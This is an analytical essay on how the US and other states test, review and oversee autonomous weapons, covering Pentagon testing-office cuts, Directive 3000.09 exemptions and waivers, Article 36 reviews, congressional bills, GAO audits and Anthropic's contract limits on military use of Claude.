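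The Pentagon's worry is reasonable in principle, because 25 years of remarks about radars, jammers and ships might together show an enemy where to attack, even though a single remark may be harmless. But it is a weak reason to withdraw old reports that anyone could already have copied. The Pentagon at first left the files on its website, where anyone with the direct links could still open them on 17 August, and POGO has since republished them. A foreign intelligence service would have had little trouble getting them, so the restriction mainly inconvenienced ordinary readers.

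The argument is stronger for future reports, which could contain facts adversaries do not yet know. If that is the concern, the office could leave out particular details and Congress could change the law. After the attacks of September 2001, officials briefly took the reports off the website but still gave printed copies to news organisations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that the Biden administration also tried to restrict the reports and gave up after public criticism. It quotes Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, who thinks the reports had already become much less informative about which weapons were failing.

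The office can seldom block anything, so losing its public readers seriously weakens it. Congress still receives the reports, but members rarely have time to read hundreds of pages on weapons, and journalists have often told them where to look.

### What the cuts might gain

Hegseth argues that the office duplicated work and slowed the delivery of weapons. The services do have large test organisations of their own. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, a former senior defence official said that shrinking the office was therefore unlikely to make equipment less safe, and that a change in testing standards would be more worrying. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who valued the office's work, called it "burdensome" and thought trimming its role, which had grown over the years, might make sense.

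Some of that duplication is deliberate. The services' testers share a chain of command with the people who want the weapon, so the office provides a second check from outside it. The Pentagon could save money without removing this check by cutting training courses or research on test methods, but losing the staff who read test plans would directly weaken it.

The promised saving is $300 million a year, which is most of the office's budget but only 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that President Donald Trump has requested for fiscal 2027. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more money than that. Neither side has shown its calculations. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that by May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

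The most serious argument is about speed. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If soldiers are dying because they have no defence against drones, a flawed defence this month may save more of them than a better one next year.

Suppose the drone boat would save five lives a month and a proper test would take three months, so 15 people would die during the wait. If the test has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, it saves 10 lives on average, so the navy should send the boat now. If the fault would kill 300, the test saves 30 lives on average, and the navy should wait. But the navy doesn't know how likely or how deadly a fault is until somebody has tested for it.

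There is little evidence that operational testing causes long delays. GAO's 2015 report *DOD Operational Testing* found few significant disputes between the office and the services and only limited effects on cost and schedule. Responsible Statecraft likewise reports that independent assessments have found no undue delay, but does not name them. A programme may also blame testing for time spent repairing faults that the tests found.

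That record comes mostly from large programmes that take many years. A three-month wait hardly matters for a fighter that takes 15 years to develop, but in that time an enemy could learn to jam a drone's radio and make the drone useless. The office would have to work faster on such systems, perhaps by reviewing a standard set of trials once and then checking the results of each new version. The law already allows early models to go to troops before the office has reported.

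Faster fielding also does little good if troops won't use what they receive. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that commanders hesitate to rely on weapons whose limits nobody has explained to them, so less testing can mean slower adoption. The two former directors offer no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, since a captain who knows that an autonomous boat misses skiffs at dusk can still use it at noon.

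In its annual report, the office itself endorses the demand for speed. It promises to support Hegseth's overhaul of weapons buying and to reduce or even eliminate the separation between company, developmental and operational testing. With fewer staff, it would then rely more on the company's own data.

### A command that tests the weapons it uses

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would make a larger change for autonomous systems. Section 917 would allow the Pentagon to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, much like the autonomous warfare command that Hegseth plans. The new command would train forces, write doctrine and have its own budget line. Its commander would also become the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

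As a safeguard, *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) preserves the independent office's responsibilities for any programme on its oversight list. It also caps the command's contracts at $20 million when it buys equipment for experiments, tests and first fielding. The Secretary would have to report to Congress each year on how well the command has performed as a test authority, and could use the reports to recommend changes to the exception for listed programmes.

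The safeguard's protection therefore depends on which weapons are on the list. A listed drone boat would still get an outside evaluation. If the boat were too cheap or too new to be listed, the command could buy the first batch, write the test plan, supply the crews, judge the results and send the boat to the strait without one. Each further cut to the list would make this possible for more weapons.

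There are good reasons to involve the command in testing. Its crews would know how they actually use the boats and what the enemy has done recently, and they could run trials without waiting for another organisation. They would also have a strong motive to find some faults, because a crew working beside an armed boat wants to know whether it might fire on them.

The command's testers have a weaker motive to look for faults that endanger other people. If the boat sometimes mistakes fishing skiffs for attack craft, the mistake doesn't endanger the crew, and the extra caution needed to prevent it might let a real attacker through. Even if the testers hide nothing, they might spend their few days at sea on jamming and engine failures and never test how the boat responds to a skiff.

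The services have a similar conflict of interest, since they already test weapons that they want. But a navy that finds a drone boat disappointing can buy crewed patrol craft instead. A command for autonomous systems would have no such alternative, and every bad result would weaken the case for its budget. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, predicts in Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* that the command would act as a "sales team" for these systems. The command would have an incentive to do so, though his prediction may be too cynical about officers whose colleagues' lives depend on the results.

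Another part of the same bill would instead expand the independent office's role, making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The new duty would be demanding, and the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. If both provisions became law, Congress would need to settle which body makes the final decision on an unlisted weapon. It could do so by listing every weapon that selects its own targets, regardless of cost. The command could still run the trials, as the services do now, while the office approved the plans and saw the raw data.

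Section 917 may be dropped from the final bill, which the House and Senate were still negotiating in early December 2026. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the new command is doubtful, including from the head of the House Armed Services Committee. But the President can create a command without waiting for Congress, as The National Law Review points out, and the Pentagon plans to name a leader for it by early January. The joint task force that deploys autonomous systems already looks set to handle their operational testing, so dropping the Senate's provision would not by itself give those systems an outside evaluator.

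## Policy approval and legal review before use

In the United States, an autonomous weapon that has done well in testing generally still needs the approval of senior Pentagon officials before it enters service, and lawyers have to review every new weapon, autonomous or not. These officials and lawyers can stop a weapon, which the independent test office mostly cannot do, but nearly all of them work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

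### Which weapons need senior approval

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version dates from January 2023. It bans no type of autonomous weapon, but it requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no formal definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats called it deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

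Autonomous weapons also need a senior review, unless their intended use falls under one of the exemptions in the Department of Defense directive:

- The weapon works only as a semi-autonomous weapon.
- It defends a base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. An operator supervises it, and its targets are equipment.
- It defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and against equipment.
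- It uses only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Supervision here means that a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but does not have to approve each shot.

Because the exemptions depend on intended use, a weapon can be exempt even if it is capable of more than that use requires. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. A commander who wanted to drop that step would need senior approval first, even if the drone stayed the same.

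The service that wants the weapon makes the first judgement about whether it is exempt. It has to document that judgement before development and again before fielding. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on doubtful cases, but only when the service asks.

### A base-defence gun and a drone boat

Suppose the Air Force wants a gun that detects drones approaching an air base and fires at them while a sergeant watches with a stop button. The gun selects its own targets, so it is an autonomous weapon, but it falls under the exemption for defending bases. The Air Force records why the exemption applies, and no under secretary has to approve the gun. The Air Force still has to test the gun realistically and have lawyers review it.

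This exemption is sensible, because people defending a base against 50 drones don't have time to decide about each one, but it is also broad. A new system like Patriot would probably qualify in its automatic mode, since it defends bases against fast missiles under an operator's supervision. Aircraft count as equipment even when people are flying them, so the exemption could cover a weapon with the same weaknesses that led Patriot to shoot down two friendly jets.

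If the navy's drone boat may attack any craft of a certain model in its patrol area, the navy has to submit it for review before formal development. For smaller programmes, that stage begins after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the working group puts the papers together and the senior reviewers make the decision. All three reviewers must approve. Two of them, or their successors, review the boat again before fielding, along with a different third official.

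| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Training, controls and procedures have demonstrated it |
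| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the system under such conditions |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Correction | No separate item | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
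| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The navy might avoid all this by describing the boat's job differently, even though the boat, its software and the fishing skiffs nearby would be the same. If the boat escorted uncrewed supply vessels through the strait and fired on craft that threatened them, it could fall under the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels. Unlike the exemption for bases, that one is not limited to fast or massed attacks.

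### No pass mark

The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the engagement or ask the operator. These requirements apply whether or not the weapon is on the independent test office's oversight list. But for an unlisted weapon, the reviewers may have only the service's own evaluation and whatever the test office's representative on the working group can add.

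The directive ties sufficient confidence to the harm a mistaken attack could do and sets no number, so a boat that might kill a fishing crew needs stronger evidence than one that only jams radios. It defines minimising failures as reducing mistaken attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, because otherwise the safest weapon would be one that never fires. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves reviewers to decide how much evidence is enough. One group of officials could accept 400 passes by hired trawlers and another could demand 2,995 encounters with skiffs, and both would comply with the directive.

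A modified version of an autonomous boat needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. Nobody has publicly defined "substantially". Retraining the boat's classifier on more pictures of the same skiffs probably would not require a new review, although it could change how the boat behaves. If the enemy starts using a new jammer but the boat stays the same, the navy must monitor the change and decide whether to test again, but the boat does not automatically need new approval.

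### Waivers and missing records

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. As the directive is worded, a waiver does not remove the separate requirements to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The report must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. This prevents a waiver from staying secret indefinitely, but it doesn't delay the weapon. A drone boat that met 200 fishing vessels a day would have 6,000 encounters in 30 days. If it wrongly attacked in one encounter in 1,000, it could make about six wrongful attacks before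 the committees heard of the waiver.

Outsiders do not know how well the senior review works, or whether it has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and Breaking Defense (2023) still found it unclear whether any had. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked a Pentagon official in January 2023, he said he could not comment on individual systems. If no weapon has gone through the review, the services may have proposed only exempt weapons, or the prospect of review may have discouraged them from proposing others. Officials may also have granted waivers.

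Reviewers may soon have more work. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

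### An overdue revision

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the directive needed updating. As under secretary for research and engineering, he is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and ordered yearly reviews after that.

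The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one without releasing it, but the latest text outsiders can examine is from 2023, so they cannot tell what has changed about testing.

The memorandum leaves open whether the new directive will require more or less evidence before fielding. It ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, but also to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and called for a dedicated test range if Congress funds it.

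It would be worth clarifying in any revision whether the directive covers AI agents that plan attacks. The directive applies only to weapons, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall. If an agent chooses the targets and a crew then enters them into an ordinary missile, the missile is semi-autonomous and exempt, and the agent that chose the targets may not be covered at all.

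### What a weapons review asks

Senior approval is an American policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, but many other countries are required by treaty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". It binds more than 170 states, including Britain, Russia and China, but not the United States, Israel, India or Turkey. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, under Pentagon rules that began in 1974.

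Reviewers usually start with the weapon itself. They check whether a treaty bans it, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and whether it causes injuries that serve no military purpose. They also ask whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. A rifle passes easily, and it remains a lawful weapon even if a soldier uses it unlawfully to shoot a civilian.

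That division doesn't work for an autonomous weapon, because part of the soldier's decision is now in the design. When the drone boat picks out a skiff, no person is deciding at that moment whether it carries a fisherman or an attacker. The lawyers therefore need to know how the boat distinguishes the two, how often and in what conditions it gets this wrong, and what it does when it loses contact with the officer ashore. They can't learn any of this by reading the law or looking at the boat, so they depend on the testers.

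The same error rate can also have different legal consequences in different places. Suppose the boat wrongly attacks one fishing vessel in every 1,000 it meets. That means a wrongful attack about every three years on open sea where it meets one vessel a day, but every five days in a strait where it meets 200 a day. No treaty gives a number that separates lawful from unlawful here, but lawyers could reasonably clear the boat for the open sea but not for the strait. They could also attach conditions, such as keeping the boat out of the fishing grounds.

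A legal review can be only as good as the test evidence it relies on. A lawyer who reads a clean summary of the trawler trials may not think to ask about transponders, but a tester who sat in on the review might. The lawyer could also tell the testers early that the review will depend on how the system handles skiffs at dusk, so that they have time to hire skiffs for the trials.

### When the weapon changes after the review

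Article 36 covers new weapons, and lawyers generally treat a weapon as new again once a modification alters its effects. The American directive explicitly requires legal review of modifications. Reviewing modifications works well for a shell whose explosive changes once every few years, on a known date.

Legal review before use works badly for software that engineers retrain every week. If lawyers take ten days to review each version, the next version is out before they finish. Skipping review of small updates would be risky, but reviewing every update would either halt the updates or reduce the review to a formality.

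Lawyers could instead approve a limited range of changes in advance, as American regulators can for medical devices. They might accept each new version of the boat's software if it proposes no more fishing vessels as targets than the approved version when both are tested on recordings the developers have never seen. The scheme fails if the recordings leave out the conditions in which the new version behaves differently.

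### Britain and Sweden

In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence carry out Article 36 weapons reviews. In November 2024 the ministry supplemented these reviews with JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI in defence. The rules cover AI systems across the ministry from planning to disposal, and require the main parts of the organisation to name a senior officer accountable for using AI responsibly.

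The American directive covers weapons according to what they do, while Britain's JSP 936 covers systems that use AI. A ship's gun that follows fixed rules and selects its own targets comes under the American directive, but would probably fall outside JSP 936 because it uses no AI. An AI agent that recommends targets to a headquarters would come under JSP 936, but perhaps not under the American directive. The British approach seems better suited to planning agents, but the American one has the advantage that a supplier cannot avoid it by declining to call its software AI.

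Sweden, like the United States, began reviewing weapons in 1974. It uses a committee of legal, military, medical and technical experts. This mix is useful for reviewing autonomous weapons because an engineer can question test data that a lawyer would have to take on trust. A committee is also harder for a senior officer to pressure than a single legal adviser, though it may be slower.

Only a minority of the states bound by Article 36 are known to have a regular review procedure. States are not required to publish their reviews, and few do, so outsiders can compare countries' procedures but not how often each country has rejected a weapon.

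### Ten days for a counter-drone weapon

Urgent threats can lead officials to treat these reviews as obstacles. Drones have been flying over American bases without permission, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes how safety reviews and requests for radio frequencies delayed the equipment to stop them. In a memo on counter-drone weapons signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon would not let "self-imposed restrictions" delay protection.

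The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of a memo on counter-drone systems. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Approvers must use relevant earlier approvals and test data, and must grant interim approvals where tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

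Much of this is good administration. If the Army has spent three months assessing the safety of a net-throwing drone, the Air Force gains little by repeating the work. Ten days is enough for a lawyer to review a familiar gun on a new mount. The deadline starts running only when the lawyer has the necessary information, so a lawyer who needs more test data can ask for it before then. An interim approval that expires is safer than a permanent one based on the same limited evidence.

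However, the ban on repeated reviews makes it more likely that a serious fault will be missed. If a safety review misses such a fault one time in five, two independent reviews would both miss it one time in 25. When every service relies on the first review, the chance stays at one in five, and a missed fault reaches all of them. A second review of the same test data would not be fully independent, so it would reduce the risk by less than this, but it would still reduce it.

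The exception for material changes is also difficult to apply. Someone has to judge whether a software update creates new risk before deciding whether to review it, and doing this properly takes some of the work the rule is meant to save. The same problem arises when a system is moved to a new location. A jammer that is harmless at a desert base may disrupt airliners' navigation at a base beside an airport. Whether a new location counts as a new use could matter more than the ten-day period.

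Many counter-drone weapons, like the gun at the air base, are also exempt from the senior review. Most of the checks these weapons must pass between testing and use are the safety and legal reviews that the memo shortens.

### The price of saying no

The memo also now requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, ExecutiveGov reports. The explanation goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an approver has not answered after 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected copy dated 5 November requires officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

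Making officials explain a refusal is fair, since a bad refusal can leave a base undefended. But the public terms don't also require them to send the task force a signed account of the risk when they approve a weapon. A safety officer with doubts about a weapon can approve it without filing such an account, but a refusal is recorded as a risk. In a borderline case, even a conscientious officer will feel pressure to approve.

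The September version gave a deputy general counsel for the unmanned-systems office a part in coordinating legal reviews and fielding reviews. The November correction removed that role, and the services now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Pentagon spokespersons did not explain the change. It may be only administrative, and the reviews still reach the general counsel, but they now go through a task force whose spokesman described its job as removing barriers.

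Safety reviews have a similar problem because the task force coordinates them with the unmanned-systems office. According to the National Law Review, that office is designing a new weapons-buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

One check comes from outside the Pentagon. In November, five federal departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment, according to Singsit (2026) in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*. The agreement gives the Federal Aviation Administration a part in assessing safety risks. The agency is responsible for airliner safety and has no use for the weapons, so it has good reason to ask about using them at a base beside an airport. However, because its concern is domestic civilian airspace, it would have no such role for a drone boat in a foreign strait.

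### Reviewers who work for the buyer

The three officials who would approve the drone boat are more independent than the navy's own staff. The President appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and a policy under secretary's career does not depend on whether the navy gets its boat. But the two under secretaries answer to the Secretary of Defense, so if the Secretary has built a programme around autonomous weapons, they are reviewing something their superior wants. Military lawyers are usually lower in rank and closer to the programme, although they have their own professional duties and can cite the law when they refuse.

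Insiders have better access than any outside auditor. They can read secret intelligence about the enemy and demand the raw logs, and a lawyer who joins a programme early can have the design changed while that is still cheap. In practice, the senior reviewers mostly see what the navy submits and the working group selects. They also need staff who know what to ask. Both approvals require consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But KJZZ reports that the division that helps teach programmes about the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In GAO's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with those guidelines.

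On paper these reviewers have more power than the independent test office, because a weapon that fails the senior review must not go ahead. Their main weakness is that they have no duty comparable to the test office's annual report to Congress unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. The Pentagon can reasonably keep the reviews themselves secret, since they describe what each weapon does badly. But it could publish how many weapons the officials review and refuse each year, and how many go ahead under a waiver, while revealing almost nothing useful to an enemy.

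## Checks by legislatures, auditors, suppliers and other states

The Secretary of Defense cannot dismiss a senator, a congressional auditor, the head of a software company or a foreign diplomat. These outsiders can therefore object to an autonomous weapon more freely than the Pentagon's own reviewers, although a company that objects may lose its contract. But they usually know less about how the weapon performs, and most of them cannot stop it.

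| Outside check | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Notices, reports, hearings and secret briefings | Almost anything, if it passes a law or withholds money |
| GAO, the congressional auditor | Pentagon records and officials' answers | Nothing directly |
| Supplier | Its own product, but often little about how troops use it | Limits on use, if the Pentagon accepts them |
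| Another state | What it can observe or learn from its spies, and what the owner discloses | Nothing without an agreement |

### What Congress can require

Congress has the most power because the Pentagon depends on it for money. For example, it could pay for 20 of the navy's drone boats and withhold the money for another 200 until its committees had seen how the boats behave around fishing skiffs.

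In practice, budget limits are often much less precise. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is operating under a temporary funding law until 11 December 2026 and generally cannot start new programmes in the meantime. The delay results from a dispute about total spending and affects good and bad weapons alike.

Congress can also demand information. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe how three successive defence acts have added reporting duties about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons:

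- **Fiscal 2024:** the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. If it has revised the directive without publishing the new version, the committees should know.
- **Fiscal 2025:** it must report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, including any that received a waiver.
- **Fiscal 2026:** it must give the committees the 30-day notice of any waiver in unclassified form, though it can add a secret annex.

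Congress learns more about the senior reviews than the public does. An unclassified notice makes it easier for members to raise a waiver in public. But the 2026 act does not require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon predicted, so a waiver announced for six months could continue for years without another notice. Basumallik and colleagues recommend closing that gap.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. It defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. If 60 officers supervise the drone boats, the boats' software could fall outside this definition even if it endangers many fishing crews.

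Committees also have limited time to read what they receive. Fortune (2026) cites GAO figures showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, or more than five every working day. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described using AI to draft a report in five hours instead of 200. Saving that time is sensible for a routine report. But an official who spends weeks compiling a report on a weapon may notice that two test results conflict, and could miss this if AI drafts the report quickly.

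### The Coons-Reed bill

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put much of the Pentagon's review process into law. Under the bill, the navy would need one verification before it began prototyping or formal development of the drone boat, and another before fielding it. The criteria closely follow those of the existing senior reviews.

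The bill would also make the independent test office responsible for covered weapons that are not on its oversight list, such as inexpensive drone boats that can now go without its review. Weapons the Pentagon has already deployed would need the same verification as new ones.

However, the bill would give more of the decision to an official with a stake in the result. At present three officials must approve each stage. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also promotes new technology and oversees developmental testing, would carry out both verifications, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the second.

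Each verification would be valid for three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. A boat with weekly software updates could go through about 156 versions in that time. The bill requires appropriate tests of later changes, but the test office, which has lost many of its staff, would have to decide what those tests should be.

The bill would keep the exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. The navy could still avoid the verifications by calling the drone boat an escort, and it could avoid the test office's new duty the same way.

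Another exemption would let the Secretary use a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would first have to notify the defence committees, any one of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. Courts might strike down this unusual veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress generally cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law.

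### Where the legislation stands

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed text into its defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it approved on 10 June by 18 votes to 9. Liang reports that the committee's version requires weapons to have a way to stop an attack and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the drone boat aimed at a trawler and then lost track of it, the navy would have a record to learn from even though nobody was hurt.

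The committee's version would forbid using autonomy or AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it does not directly address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether those would remain in force. The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping an attack.

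None of this was law by early December. Greenberg Traurig reports that the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but that a vote to start debating the Senate's bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise.

Both bills expire if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the proposals could return with a more powerful sponsor. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony from senior Pentagon officials.

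### Britain's inquiry of 2023

Britain's Parliament has also examined autonomous weapons, but with less power over the result. In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a temporary committee on AI in weapon systems. Its report that December, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep them under human control and give Parliament a larger role in decisions about them.

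The government had to reply to the inquiry but was free to disagree with it, and in early 2024 it declined to adopt a definition. The Ministry of Defence issued its rules for dependable AI that November, and the inquiry is one of several possible reasons it did so.

The committee published its evidence and conclusions, so anyone could check them, unlike those given in secret briefings. But it could not withhold funding for a weapon, and it closed after reporting. A permanent committee could have asked each year what had changed.

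### Ten projects out of more than 300

Legislators rarely have time to examine individual weapons, so Congress often asks GAO to investigate. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) traces the October 2026 review of Pentagon AI to a request in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each, and one official answered for each project. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance.

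GAO selected the ten projects from more than 300, and ExecutiveGov does not describe them as a random sample. The last column of the table shows the uncertainty, at 95 percent confidence, that even a random sample of ten would leave.

| Official's answer | Number | Possible share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's AI guidelines | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
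| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The six teams that identified risks are not necessarily the worst, because a careful team finds risks that a careless one misses. A project may also have a good monitoring plan that an official working on it doesn't know about, and KJZZ notes that some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the survey shows that these gaps exist, though not how common they are or whether the other projects are safe. If 30 of 300 projects had a dangerous fault, a random sample of ten would miss all 30 about a third of the time.

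GAO's findings about the Pentagon's management are firmer because they do not depend on the ten projects. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said that during this gap they had problems that more collaboration might have eased.

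The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but GAO had published the review only eight days earlier. The delay in acting on an older recommendation is more worrying. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce and urged it to set a timeline for doing so. Almost three years later, GAO was asking Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act.

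GAO also cannot publish everything it learns. GAO (2022) is a public version of an earlier review of military AI and omits information the Pentagon considered sensitive. Members of Congress can ask for the full version, but outside engineers who might spot a flaw in the evidence usually cannot.

### Anthropic's two contract limits

The company that builds a system may know about weaknesses that neither GAO nor Congress would think to look for. It can also refuse to sell the system for a use it considers unsafe. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tested how effective such a refusal could be.

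The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under an agreed usage policy. That September it insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

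In late February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Formal notices followed in March under two different laws. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

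Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026) reports that he accepts the military's right to make operational decisions and says the two limits concern only "high-level usage areas".

His caution is reasonable given how little evidence there is. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative models such as Claude, so it provides no agreed way to show they are ready. But a contract limit is not a test result, and outsiders cannot learn from it what error rate Anthropic would accept or what evidence would persuade it to lift the restriction. The limit is also the same for a weapon on the open sea and one among fishing boats, although the second needs much stronger evidence.

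The Pentagon believes private companies should not be able to restrict military operations, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. There is a good democratic argument for this, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive whose rules leave soldiers without a tool they need. If suppliers set different limits, commanders might also struggle to know which software they could use in an emergency. And a company that sets its own limits can abandon them when it wants a contract.

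That argument justifies buying from another supplier, but not punishing a company for declining to sell. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one of the two designations was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology worked, which the company could have corrected if officials had asked.

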